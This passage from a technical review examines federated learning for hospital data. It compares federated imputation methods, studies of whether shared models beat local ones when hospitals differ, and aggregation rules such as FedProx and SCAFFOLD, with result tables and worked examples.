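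Tests on centralized data give some guidance. Kazijevs and Samad compared deep imputation methods on five health datasets and found that no single method was best on all of them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases*, found that models with built-in support for missing values predicted better than those using elaborate imputation, and needed much less computation. They recommend flagging imputed values. Their best models were decision trees, which can send patients with a missing value down whichever branch reduces the error. FedAvg cannot average such trees directly, because two hospitals' trees may split on different variables in different places, so hospitals that want to train them together need another method.

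### Federated Markov imputation

Düsing and Cimiano tested how unequal measurement intervals affect a federated model. They used data from 28,610 patients in MIMIC-IV, with seven intensive care units as the clients. They trained a small recurrent network with FedAvg for 50 rounds to predict whether a patient develops sepsis within 30 hours of admission, using 25 variables from the first six hours. In one setting, all units kept hourly data. In the other, the researchers reduced the data from four randomly chosen units to one reading every two hours for two of them and one every three hours for the other two.

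Their remedy, federated Markov imputation (FMI), lets units with hourly data teach the others how patients typically change from one hour to the next. It has three steps:

1. Each unit divides each variable's range into bins, such as low, mid and high. It then counts how often patients move from one bin to another between adjacent hours, using only recorded values.
2. The server adds up the counts with secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the total but no unit's contribution. The totals give a shared matrix $T$, in which $T(i,j)$ is the probability of moving from bin $i$ to bin $j$ in one hour.
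3. Each unit fills a gap between bins $a$ and $c$ with the bin $j$ that maximises $T(a,j)\,T(j,c)$, and uses the midpoint of that bin as the value.

Suppose the shared matrix is

| From \ to | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mid | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| High | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

and a patient is low at hour 1 and mid at hour 3. If the patient was low at hour 2, the two moves have a joint probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the patient was mid, it is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and high is impossible. FMI fills in mid. The choice is close, at 53% to 47%, but the model receives the value as if it were certain. With two missing hours, as in the three-hourly units, the method looks for the most probable path. For a patient who goes from low to mid this is low, mid, mid, mid, with a probability of 0.192. The method also smooths: between two low readings it always fills in low,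 so it can never restore a brief peak.

The AUCs were as follows:

| Unit | Interval after thinning | Mean imputation, all hourly | Mean imputation, thinned | FMI, all hourly | FMI, thinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1 h | 0.852 | 0.874 | 0.865 | 0.920 |
| Trauma | 1 h | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.916 | 0.920 |
| Cardiac vascular | 1 h | 0.540 | 0.754 | 0.825 | 0.778 |
| Surgical | 2 h | 0.893 | 0.861 | 0.907 | 0.885 |
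| Coronary | 2 h | 0.855 | 0.818 | 0.831 | 0.845 |
| Medical/surgical | 3 h | 0.870 | 0.596 | 0.895 | 0.804 |
| Neurological | 3 h | 0.845 | 0.518 | 0.882 | 0.850 |
| Mean as published | | 0.863 | 0.796 | 0.888 | 0.863 |
| Plain average of the units | | 0.823 | 0.760 | 0.874 | 0.857 |

When each unit filled missing values with its own mean, thinning reduced the published mean AUC from 0.863 to 0.796. AUC fell most in the three-hourly units, and in the neurological one it fell almost to the level of guessing. With FMI, the mean AUC after thinning was 0.863, and the two three-hourly units reached 0.804 and 0.850.

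Mean imputation and FMI started from the same readings, and FMI adds no information about the individual patient. The neurological unit's two remaining readings per variable were evidently enough for an AUC of 0.850, so mean imputation must have put them in a form that the shared model could not use. False swings like those in the heart-rate example are a likely cause. If so, carrying the last value forward might have recovered much of the loss without any federated imputation. Düsing and Cimiano didn't test that, or the use of flags, elapsed time or a three-hour grid. Their only other baseline was Markov imputation from each unit's own transitions, which had a mean AUC of 0.871 on the hourly data, compared with 0.888 for FMI. This local version cannot work at a thinned unit, which has no adjacent hourly readings from which to count transitions.

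The size of the benefit is uncertain for other reasons too. The published means differ from the plain averages of the seven units, and the paper doesn't explain their calculation. The plain averages show the same pattern, with a loss of 0.063 under mean imputation and 0.017 under FMI. Thinning can also hardly explain the changes in some units. The cardiac vascular unit kept its hourly data, yet its AUC under mean imputation rose from 0.540 to 0.754 when other units' data were thinned. The shared model may have fitted the hourly units better once the others had less to contribute, but a change this large also suggests unstable training. The results also cover only one assignment of intervals to units.

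The thinning was artificial, and all the units belong to one hospital. Deleting readings on a fixed schedule makes them missing completely at random, whereas in practice staff measure more often when a patient gets worse. After thinning, all the hourly transitions came from the medical, trauma and cardiac vascular units. Using them for neurological patients assumes that those patients change in the same way. Applied three times, the example hourly matrix predicts that 53% of patients who are low now will be mid three hours later. A coarse unit could partly check the assumption by comparing that figure with its own records. The assumption would be less safe across hospitals with different treatment habits.

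The study shows that better imputation makes the shared model more accurate at units with sparse data. It reports no local models either, so it doesn't show whether those units should join.

### Sharing a model across intervals

*PiXTime* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids a common grid by keeping part of the model local. It cuts each client's series into pieces that cover the same length of time, say six hours, however many readings they contain. Each client has its own input layer, which converts a piece into a standard list of numbers, and its own output layer. The server averages only the middle of the network. On electricity transformer data, a federation that mixed hourly and finer series had a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.055 when every client had the finer series. Across five comparisons, the improvement over the finer series alone ranged from nothing measurable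 to 7%. None of these data come from health care. The clients differed only in measurement interval, and machines took the readings on a schedule, so the timing carried no clinical information.

### Imputation when clients have different gaps

One client may hold the values that another lacks. *Federated Incomplete Tabular Data Prediction with Missing Complementarity* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two banks. The first has few records of high incomes because its wealthy customers don't disclose them, and the second has complete income data but lacks low credit scores. Each can supply the part of the distribution that the other is missing. Hospital A, which tests everyone's lactate, could help B in the same way.

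Cafe is a federated imputation method built on this idea. *Fed-ReMasker* (Papathanail, Poursoleymani and colleagues, 2026) explains that each client trains two models per variable, one to predict its value from the other variables and one to predict whether that value will be missing. Cafe compares the clients' missingness models to score how well each pair of clients complement each other. It combines these scores with sample sizes to give each client its own weighted average of the imputation models. A hospital that tests only its sickest patients can then give more weight to one that tests everyone, whereas FedAvg would weight hospitals by sample size alone.

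Rutgers' *Privacy Friendly Federated Missing Data Processing for Improved ML and Downstream Analysis* reports that Cafe outperforms even imputation models with access to all the data. This is possible because a personalised model can suit a client better than a single pooled one, but the page is an offer to license the invention. Papathanail and colleagues provide an outside comparison. They divided 9,313 intensive-care patients from the public PhysioNet collection among three to ten artificial clients, then removed some values at every client and all values of some variables at particular clients. The table gives the root mean square error of the imputed values, divided by each variable's range.

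| Imputation method | Some values missing | Variable absent at the client |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all clients | 0.115 | 0.136 |
| Fed-MIWAE | 0.142 | 0.225 |
| Cafe | 0.122 | 0.165 |
| FedHF-Impute | 0.114 | 0.136 |
| Fed-ReMasker | 0.105 | 0.128 |

Cafe did worse here than filling every gap with the overall mean, although it came second on average across the benchmark's nine datasets. The intensive-care variables were only weakly correlated, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.085, so one variable was little help in predicting another. The design also gave Cafe little information to use, because values went missing at random, with no pattern specific to any client. The benchmark therefore shows that Cafe can do harm when its premise doesn't hold, but it doesn't test Cafe on the problem it was designed for.

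The benchmark is easier than real intensive care data in other ways. Its designers kept only the last reading of each variable, so differences in timing had no effect. They needed true values to score against, so they dropped variables with more than 20% of values missing and then every patient with a remaining gap, which excluded the patients whom doctors tested least.

Other researchers prefer to adapt the prediction model to the gaps. Zhang and colleagues use complementarity to weight the prediction models directly, because errors in imputed values can grow in the resulting predictions. In *Learning Reconfigurable Representations for Multimodal Federated Learning with Missing Data*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) have each client learn a profile of its missing data, which adjusts the shared model to that client. The server groups similar profiles so that clients with similar gaps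 can learn from one another. On ECG and sleep recordings, FedAvg's performance fell quickly as more data went missing, and their method improved performance by up to 36% when the gaps were severe. Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Imputation for Within-Modality Missingness in Multi-Modal Federated Learning* that such implicit representations often fail to recover the true distribution of the missing data, so they impute the missing values explicitly.

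### Variables that a hospital never records

A hospital that records a variable for only some of its patients can use their data to impute it for the rest. A hospital that never records the variable has no such data, as *Multiple imputation for analysis of incomplete data in distributed health data networks* points out. Researchers may then have to exclude that hospital from any analysis that needs the variable, or else drop the variable for every hospital. In eICU, the first option would exclude most hospitals from any model that uses microbiology.

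A method that works well for scattered gaps can fail when a client never recorded a variable at all. *Fed-MIWAE* (2023) trains a neural network to impute missing values and shares it by federated averaging. On imaging and clinical scores from an Alzheimer's disease study, divided into artificial sites, it did better than local imputation and about as well as imputation on pooled data. For variables that a client never recorded, its error in the PhysioNet benchmark was 0.225, far worse than filling in the mean, and it came last on all nine datasets.

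FedHF-Impute, introduced in *Federated Imputation under Heterogeneous Feature Spaces* (2026), fills in missing values when clients, such as hospitals, record only some of the same variables. It builds a network of related variables from the correlations at each client and passes information along it, so a hospital without one test can use related tests that it does have. According to Papathanail and colleagues, the original evaluation gave each of four clients 60% of the variables, but tested the method only on values deliberately deleted from variables the client did record. When Papathanail and colleagues tested it on the variables a client lacked entirely, it did no better on PhysioNet than filling in the mean.

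Their own Fed-ReMasker hides some of the recorded values during training and learns to reconstruct them, so it can treat an absent variable as another hidden value. It had the lowest error, but for absent variables in PhysioNet that error was only 6% below that of filling in the mean. In NHANES, an American population health survey with stronger correlations, the reduction was 35%. The data seem to limit accuracy more than federation does, since over all datasets Fed-ReMasker's error was only 3% above that of the same network trained on pooled records. Federated imputation can use whatever relation exists between tests, but in intensive care that relation may be too weak to replace a missing test.

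Estimating a variable that a hospital doesn't record is harder when hospitals also have different patients. When Papathanail and colleagues formed clients by grouping similar patients, Fed-ReMasker's error on PhysioNet rose from 0.116 to 0.130 for absent variables but hardly changed for scattered gaps. An absent variable can be estimated only from other hospitals' records, which in this case describe a different kind of patient. The size of this effect is uncertain because the experiment had only three repetitions, with a standard deviation of up to 0.028.

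### Hospitals that differ in ordinary practice

No published study appears to have tested federated models on hospitals whose measurement intervals differ in ordinary practice. Research on federated learning in healthcare has paid little attention to missing data of any kind. *Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare*, a review of 89 papers, found that most didn't mention whether their data had missing values, and that only two considered imputation.

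There is some evidence on naturally occurring differences in missing data. *Federated causal discovery in medicine* describes a study of 19 gynaecological cancer clinics where patterns of missing data varied with local workflow, referrals and documentation. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, from 2022, transferred models for predicting 48-hour mortality between two eICU hospitals that under-record to different degrees, but did not use federated training. Every input was 1 or 0, and a 0 could mean either that the patient lacked a condition or that nobody had recorded it. When every zero was treated as missing, the only recorded values left to learn from were ones, so the whole dataset became ones and the model could predict only the average death rate. The two hospitals probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of missingness.

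The best evidence from real hospitals concerns whether advance notice from the ambulance is associated with a shorter wait for a brain scan. Lian, Jiang and Long (2026), in *D3MI*, studied this in 36,422 stroke patients at 67 hospitals in the US state of Georgia. Among the 15 largest hospitals, the record of advance notice was missing for under 1% of patients at one and over 55% at another. Where staff had recorded it, the share of patients with advance notice ranged from 12% to nearly 100%.

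The D3MI method gives each hospital its own baseline in the imputation model and shares the other parameters across hospitals. It also fills each gap several times with random draws, so the final estimate reflects the uncertainty that is lost when FMI fills in a single value. With D3MI, advance notice was associated with a wait about 21% shorter. With two federated methods that use one imputation model for all hospitals, the wait was about 16% shorter, and the confidence intervals barely overlapped. The true figure is unknown, but D3MI's estimate nearly matched that of the standard method applied to pooled records.

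In simulations, filling in missing values with a single imputation model could produce larger errors than discarding incomplete records. With 600 patients at five strongly differing sites and one incomplete yes-or-no variable, the two single-model methods had errors above 1.0, compared with 0.34 for discarding incomplete records and 0.32 for D3MI. The single-model methods came much closer to D3MI when the sites differed only weakly. All the missing values in these simulations were missing at random, and Lian and colleagues expect biased results when they are not. The method cannot correct for values that are missing because doctors skipped a test they expected to be normal.

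## Does a shared model still beat a hospital's own when patients and practices differ?

Researchers can isolate the effect of a difference between hospitals by dividing one dataset so that the clients differ in a chosen way. Mitrovska, Safari and colleagues (2024) did this in *Secure federated learning for Alzheimer's disease detection*, using brain scans from 618 people, 166 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. They trained a neural network with FedAvg to recognise the disease. Their test sets contained equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

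### Artificial differences

| How the clients differed | Pooled accuracy | Shared accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate difference (three clients) | 83.3% | 82.9% |
| Number of people | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| One client with only women, one with only men | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| One younger client, one older | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| One diagnosis per client | 81.0% | 64.2% |
| The same, after exchanging a quarter of each client's data | 81.0% | 78.2% |

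Only the difference in diagnosis did serious harm. When one client held only Alzheimer's patients and the other only healthy people, the shared model trailed the pooled one by 20.7% in relative terms, or 16.8 percentage points, which is more than half of the pooled model's lead over guessing. (The results table lists three clients for this test, but the text describes two.) After Mitrovska and colleagues replaced a quarter of each client's data with data from the other group, the shared model trailed by only 3.5%.

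A client whose data contain only one diagnosis can reduce its training error to almost nothing by predicting that diagnosis for everyone, so its updates contain little about what distinguishes a diseased brain. Its local model would be useless for the same reason. Mitrovska and colleagues trained no local models, but one that always gives the same answer would score 50% on their test. The shared model therefore performed worst in the case where clients could least rely on local models.

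Milasheuski, Barbieri and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Environments*, tested more kinds of difference on ordinary tabular medical data. They divided 5,110 public records, labelled by stroke risk, among six simulated hospitals, two of which took part in each round. For some tests they drew each hospital's share of the positive cases, or of all records, from a Dirichlet distribution. The shares are nearly equal when the distribution's parameter α is 10 and very unequal when it is 0.1. For other tests they gave each hospital a different band of ages or of body mass index (BMI), using bands with either equal numbers of patients or equal widths. The table shows accuracy after 50 rounds.

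| Difference between hospitals | Local | Shared (FedAvg) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the outcome, α = 0.1 | 0.509 | 0.614 | 0.768 |
| Frequency of the outcome, α = 0.3 | 0.536 | 0.631 | 0.738 |
| Number of records, α = 0.1 | 0.674 | 0.755 | 0.794 |
| Number of records, α = 0.3 | 0.703 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| BMI, equal numbers | 0.731 | 0.785 | 0.812 |
| BMI, equal widths | 0.627 | 0.677 | 0.805 |
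| Age, equal numbers | 0.493 | 0.694 | 0.807 |
| Age, equal widths | 0.522 | 0.572 | 0.805 |

Unequal site sizes did little harm here, as in the Alzheimer's study. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* even reports better results with one large site and seven small ones than with eight equal sites holding the same total amount of data.

Age bands did more harm than BMI bands because age is closely related to stroke. Stroke rates therefore differ between age bands, but are almost the same across BMI bands with equal numbers of patients. In the Alzheimer's study, the two age groups were only about ten years apart on average, which may be why age made no difference there.

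Much of the harm from age bands came from client drift. SCAFFOLD, which corrects for drift, had an accuracy of 0.805 for bands with equal numbers of patients and 0.791 for bands of equal width, close to the pooled results. FedAvg was unstable with bands of equal width, and its accuracy fell from 0.644 after 30 rounds to 0.572 after 50. When the outcome was unevenly spread, SCAFFOLD reached only 0.644 at either value of α.

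The low local scores don't prove that these hospitals needed a federation. A hospital whose patients nearly all have the same label could be right about most of them by always predicting that label, so an average of 0.509 almost certainly means that the test patients were unlike the hospital's own. The comparison shows how well a local model would work for everyone, but a hospital deciding whether to join needs to know how well that model would work for the hospital's own patients.

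### Seven hospitals with different patients and drugs

Rajendran, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Data heterogeneity in federated learning with Electronic Health Records*, compared shared models with hospitals' own at seven eICU hospitals, each with at least 500 beds. They used data from the first one or two days of a stay to predict kidney injury over the next 24 hours, and they predicted sepsis six hours before onset. They tested every model on each hospital's own patients. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC among the seven hospitals for logistic regression.

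| Task | Local | Pooled | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, from 24 hours of data | 0.680–0.809 | 0.672–0.742 | 0.742–0.834 |
| Kidney injury, from 48 hours of data | 0.680–0.809 | 0.683–0.744 | 0.722–0.835 |
| Sepsis | 0.771–0.834 | 0.731–0.800 | 0.833–0.862 |

For sepsis, the AUC ranges show that nearly every hospital did better with the shared model. The lowest shared AUC was 0.833 and the highest local AUC was 0.834, so no hospital can have lost more than 0.001. For kidney injury, the ranges overlap more, so a hospital with a strong local model could have done worse with the shared one.

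These hospitals differed a good deal. At one, 88% of the patients were in a mixed medical and surgical unit, compared with 16% at another. A third hospital had half its patients in a cardiac unit, which three of the others did not have. In the sepsis data, between 2% and 20% of patients developed sepsis, depending on the hospital. Only 22 of the 254 drugs in the data were used at all seven hospitals.

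Rajendran and colleagues ranked the predictors at each hospital by SHAP values, which measure how far each variable moves a model's prediction. Laboratory results and vital signs were important at most hospitals, above all creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Predictors that mattered at only a few hospitals tended to be drugs and demographic characteristics.

Rajendran and colleagues suggest that specialisation explains the differences in drugs. A cardiac unit may give the diuretic furosemide to a heart-failure patient who develops kidney injury, while a medical unit may give fluids to a patient with the same injury and septic shock. The same prescription can then indicate a different risk at each hospital, so $P(y \mid x)$ differs. Even the relation between the last creatinine value and risk differed between hospitals.

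The shared model relied on the predictors that most hospitals had in common and gave little weight to the local ones. It still generally did better than the local models. Losing information from the local predictors apparently hurt performance less than estimating the effects of 354 variables from one hospital's patients.

### Why sharing seemed to beat pooling

The shared model also beat the one trained on pooled records. This must be due to how Rajendran and colleagues trained the models, not to the data. Anyone who holds all the records can split them by hospital and run FedAvg, so pooling can produce any model that sharing can.

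All the models used a step size of 0.001, batches of 64 patients and 200 passes through the training data. Pooling the hospitals' data meant more batches in each pass, so the pooled model for kidney injury took about 54,000 steps, while the average hospital's local model took about 7,800. If the federation ran for 200 rounds of one pass each, the shared model also took only about 7,800 averaged steps.

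A model whose weights start near zero tends to keep them smaller if it trains for fewer steps, which works like a penalty on complexity and can improve predictions for new patients. Rajendran and colleagues found that the shared model's weights were closer to zero than the pooled model's, and suggest this may explain the shared model's success. The step counts could also explain why the pooled model did worse than the local ones. Stopping the pooled model's training earlier would have tested this.

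Class weighting may have contributed. Because the outcome was rare, each hospital in the federation gave extra weight to its own positive cases. Sepsis was ten times as common at one hospital as at another, so a pooled model with one set of class weights for all hospitals can reduce its error by learning to recognise the hospital, for instance from a drug that only one hospital uses. Recognising the hospital doesn't help the model rank patients within it, which is what these AUCs measure.

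The shared model's advantage over pooled training was also inconsistent. When a small neural network replaced logistic regression, the pooled model's AUC for predicting kidney injury from 24 hours of data was 0.780 to 0.827, within the shared model's range of 0.732 to 0.839. Rajendran and colleagues doubt that the result generalises. In larger eICU federations, Tertulino and colleagues found that federated training matched pooled training across 49 hospitals, and they cite an earlier study of 31 hospitals in which it came close to the pooled result.

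The fixed settings also weaken the comparison with local models. A hospital training its own model would normally choose the penalty and stopping point itself, and that tuning might have narrowed the gap.

### Uneven gains across care units

The study of Markov imputation in seven Boston care units did not establish whether those units should join a federation. Düsing and Cimiano (2025), in *Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning*, trained local models for the same units. Like the earlier study, they predicted sepsis within the first 30 hours, but they used any six-hour stretch of data rather than only the first six hours. The AUCs are averages over five splits of the patients into training and test sets.

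| Unit | Patients | Local | Shared | Pooled | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 6,056 | 0.771 | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.009 |
| Medical/surgical | 5,499 | 0.722 | 0.791 | 0.778 | 0.069 |
| Medical | 4,379 | 0.786 | 0.809 | 0.781 | 0.023 |
| Surgical | 3,998 | 0.732 | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.037 |
| Neurological | 3,507 | 0.614 | 0.634 | 0.718 | 0.020 |
| Cardiac vascular | 3,460 | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.883 | 0.014 |
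| Coronary | 1,711 | 0.757 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.036 |

Every unit gained, but the gains did not consistently rise or fall with unit size. The largest unit gained least and the second largest gained most. The smaller gains are within the variation between test sets (standard deviation 0.01 to 0.04).

Pooling raised the neurological unit's AUC by 0.104, so the other units' records were useful for its patients, but FedAvg delivered only a fifth of that improvement. Düsing and Cimiano attribute the unit's poor results to its data being unlike those of the other units. The unit also has only 12% of all patients, so it has little influence on a weighted average.

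The shared model recognised sepsis almost two hours earlier than the local models on average, and more than three hours earlier in the neurological unit. These figures count only patients who did develop sepsis, so a model that raised more alarms would also seem early. The shared model's better AUCs suggest that extra alarms do not fully explain the gain. Sharing helped most with forecasts far ahead. It improved the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by 0.02 to 0.07 for predictions 25 hours in advance, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for predictions one hour in advance.

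### Breast-cancer centres with few deaths

Cancer centres can have far fewer outcomes to train a model on. *Federated Survival Analysis in Healthcare* (Moreno-Blasco, Ihalapathirana and colleagues, 2026) used public records from breast-cancer centres to predict how long patients would survive. The five centres in its main test each had 162 to 311 patients and 9 to 59 deaths. The study left out a sixth centre because it had only three deaths.

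Survival models have to allow for patients who were still alive when observation ended. The C-index, the usual measure of how well these models rank patients, extends the AUC to such data by counting only pairs in which we know who died first. Moreno-Blasco and colleagues compared Cox regression, the standard statistical method; DeepSurv, which replaces Cox's weighted sum of patient characteristics with a neural network; and a random survival forest, which is a collection of decision trees. To share a forest, each centre sends some of its trees to the server, which combines them without averaging any parameters.

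| Model | Centres | Local | Shared | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 5 | 0.598 | 0.611 | 0.732 |
| DeepSurv | 5 | 0.618 | 0.727 | 0.707 |
| Random survival forest | 5 | 0.687 | 0.724 | 0.746 |
| Cox regression | 4 | 0.566 | 0.594 | 0.702 |
| DeepSurv | 4 | 0.578 | 0.671 | 0.677 |
| Random survival forest | 4 | 0.615 | 0.678 | 0.722 |

Federated training barely helped Cox regression, although pooling the data helped it a great deal. Cox training compares each patient who dies with everyone still under observation at that time, and in a federation each centre can compare only its own patients. This restriction cannot fully explain the small gain, because DeepSurv has it too and gained about 0.1. The benefit of joining a federation evidently depends on the model as well as the data.

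The results with four centres are more reliable than those with five. A local model doesn't depend on which other centres take part, so the local forests' average C-index must have fallen from 0.687 to 0.615 because the fifth centre was dropped. That centre's local C-index works out at about 0.98, which is almost perfect. But it had only nine deaths, and only some of them were in the test set, so its score is weak evidence of the model's quality.

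The pooled models also predicted survival probabilities poorly, which the C-index does not measure. With five centres, their integrated Brier score (the average squared error of those probabilities) was between 0.245 and 0.290, compared with 0.138 to 0.155 for the shared models. Predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone at all times would score about 0.25. Centres with such different follow-up periods (the longest ranged from about 9 to 24 years) may need separate baseline survival curves, even when one model ranks their patients well.

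### When a hospital has enough data of its own

In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on national registry data from Danish and Norwegian patients who had undergone surgery.

| Model | AUC in Denmark | AUC in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Norwegian | 0.784 | 0.802 |
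| Shared | 0.805 | 0.791 |

The shared model did not beat either country's own model on that country's patients. Denmark's own model was as good as the shared one, and Norway's was 0.011 better, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. The shared model performed almost exactly like the Danish model in both countries, perhaps because Denmark supplied more of the data.

In Wiqvist and colleagues' study, the shared model's AUC differed by 0.014 between the countries and the Danish model's by 0.015, so on this measure the shared model clearly improved only on the Norwegian one. They conclude that federated learning improves generalisability because the shared model's difference was the smallest. The result still matters for a health service that would otherwise import a model. In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, a model from one Florida centre lost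 accuracy at a second centre where many procedure codes were missing, and the shared model lost less. A shared model can therefore be safer for a hospital than another hospital's model, even if it is no better than the hospital's own.

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, measured how the benefit of a shared model changes as a hospital's own data grow. They used 122,251 intensive-care hospitalisations from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV dataset. Experts had already converted all three sets of records to a common format.

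The models process a patient's record much as a language model processes text. Each hospitalisation becomes a sequence of coded events, such as an order for an albumin test or a transfer out of the emergency department, and a network with 77 million parameters learns to predict the next event. A separate logistic regression then predicts each of 12 later outcomes, such as death or mechanical ventilation, from the network's internal summary of the first 24 hours. The table gives the average AUC over these outcomes after one pass through the data.

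| | Chicago | Northwestern | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 22,000 | about 65,800 | 34,495 |
| Local | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Shared (FedAvg) | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| Pooled | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |

With all the local data available, the shared model did no better than the local one at any of the three sites. Pooling the data added 0.008 to 0.020, but averaging the models lost all of that gain.

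Five passes through the local data, with some extra regularisation, raised the local AUCs to 0.801, 0.809 and 0.821. Each institution therefore gained more from training longer on its own records than from a single pass through the pooled data. With the longer training, pooling added only 0.003 to 0.009. Pooling also improved a conventional decision-tree method by just 0.002 on average, so the small gain isn't specific to this kind of network. Better aggregation could therefore have achieved little here.

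The results changed when Burkhart and colleagues trained the local network on fewer patients. With the smallest samples, a model shared by the other two institutions generally did better than the local one, even though it was never trained on the target institution's patients. The local model caught up at roughly 3,000 training examples, though this number varied somewhat between institutions and measures. A model shared by all three institutions kept its advantage for longer, but that advantage also shrank as local data increased.

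### Which hospitals gain

*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* most clearly tests whether a site's size explains how much it gains from federated learning. Haiti, the largest site with 13,456 patients, gained almost nothing in any of four prediction tasks. Mexico, with 1,424 patients, and two Honduran sites, with 382 and 283, gained substantially more. The researchers then mixed the patients and redistributed them so that the sites differed only in size. Smaller sites still generally gained more, but the gains often differed from those at the real sites. Among the real sites, one Honduran site had gained much more than the other despite their similar size. Size therefore explains part of the benefit, and the rest depends on how a site's patients and records compare with those at the other sites.

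Other studies agree about small hospitals:

- *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* measured the tilt of the base of the spine on medical images. At two hospitals with few images, FedAvg reduced the average error from 16.5° to 6.9° and from 11.1° to 5.4°. At two with many images, the reductions were from 5.9° to 5.1° and from 6.5° to 4.9°.
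- In a national network of surgical centres, *Exploring the limits of localization* found that a federated model predicted kidney injury better than the local model at the vast majority of hospitals, and that those with fewer cases benefited most. Each additional hospital in the network brought a smaller improvement.
- *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports improvements at 24 of 25 blood-donation centres, with a method that also adapts the model to each centre. The centres with the weakest local models gained most. Some of that may be chance, since a local model that came out badly by accident is likely to look improved after any retraining.

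These results fit the break-even calculation for two averages, in which a hospital can tolerate less difference from its partners as its own data grow. But a hospital needs more patients when the outcome is rare or the model has many inputs, so 3,000 examples is not a general threshold.

The number of outcomes can matter more than the number of patients. In the sepsis data of Rajendran and colleagues, the largest of the seven hospitals had 5,919 patients but only 89 cases of sepsis, the fewest of any. The smallest had 2,276 patients and 459 cases. A hospital with few cases may have good reason to join a shared model, even if it has the most patients and FedAvg gives it the most weight.

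Hospitals gain least from a shared model when they have thousands of patients, many recorded outcomes and a well-tuned model of their own. Examples include the sites in Haiti and Norway and the three American institutions. It is harder to say whether small hospitals with unusual patients would benefit, because their own models are weak but the shared model may not suit their patients either. Grouping them with similar hospitals might help.

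A hospital with few outcomes will also find it hard to check whether the shared model beats its own. If the hospital with 89 sepsis cases sets aside a fifth of its patients for testing, the test set will have about 18 cases, and an AUC of 0.8 will have a standard error of roughly 0.06. Testing both models on the same patients cancels some of that error, but the hospital could still easily miss a real gain or loss of 0.02 or 0.03.

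## How much do better aggregation rules help?

A better aggregation rule can recover only the performance that averaging loses. In the stroke records that Milasheuski and colleagues divided by age, averaging lost a great deal, and SCAFFOLD recovered most of it. At the three American institutions that Burkhart and colleagues studied, well-trained local models gained so little from pooling that no rule could have added much. Some rules change the local training, others change the server's step, and others change the choice of patients or hospitals.

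### Changing the local training

FedProx adds a penalty to each hospital's loss for moving away from the model $w^t$ that the server sent:

$$h_k(w) = F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w^t\rVert^2.$$

The server then averages as in FedAvg, and $\mu = 0$ gives FedAvg itself. In the two-hospital example, A's optimum is 0, B's is 10 and the joint optimum is 8. Suppose that each hospital minimises its penalised loss exactly. With $\mu=1$, A returns $w^t/2$ and B returns $8 + w^t/5$. Their average equals $w^t$ at $4/0.65 = 6.15$, so the model settles there, compared with 5 when there is no penalty. A stronger penalty brings it closer to 8 but slows the training:

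| μ | Resting value | Rounds to settle* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.18 | 3 |
| 1 | 6.15 | 7 |
| 10 | 7.59 | 32 |
| 100 | 7.95 | 273 |

*Rounds needed to come within 0.01 of the resting value, starting from 0.

FedAvg with a single local step per round reached 8.00 in 24 rounds. FedProx with $\mu=10$ is therefore slower and still misses the optimum. The penalty limits how far each hospital's model moves, but the model still moves towards that hospital's own optimum.

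The value of $\mu$ in FedProx can matter more than the choice between FedProx and FedAvg. In *An in-depth evaluation of federated learning on biomedical natural language processing*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained models to find biomedical terms in text, with two dissimilar text collections as clients. FedAvg had an F1 score of 0.884 for exact matches. FedProx scored 0.901 with $\mu = 0.001$ and 0.772 with $\mu = 1$.

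SCAFFOLD changes the direction of the local steps. Each hospital keeps an estimate $c_k$ of the slope of its own loss, and the server keeps the average $c$ of these estimates. A local step is then

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta_l\,\bigl(g_k(y) - c_k + c\bigr),$$

where $y$ stands for the hospital's current parameters, $g_k(y)$ for the slope of its loss there and $\eta_l$ for the local step size. The correction takes out the hospital's own typical slope and puts in the federation's. At $w=8$ in the example, $c_A = 8$, $c_B = -8$ and $c = 0$. A's corrected slope is $8-8+0=0$ and B's is $-8+8+0=0$, so neither hospital moves and the model stays at 8.

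With ten local steps and a start at 0, SCAFFOLD comes within 0.01 of 8 in four rounds if the hospitals compute their corrections at the current shared model. FedAvg also takes four rounds, but settles at 6.04. In the original SCAFFOLD algorithm of Karimireddy and colleagues, the corrections start at zero and always come from the previous round, so it takes 11 rounds. They proved that SCAFFOLD converges however much the clients differ, and at least as fast as ordinary training with one large step per round. However, hospitals have to send a correction the same size as the model and store their own between rounds.

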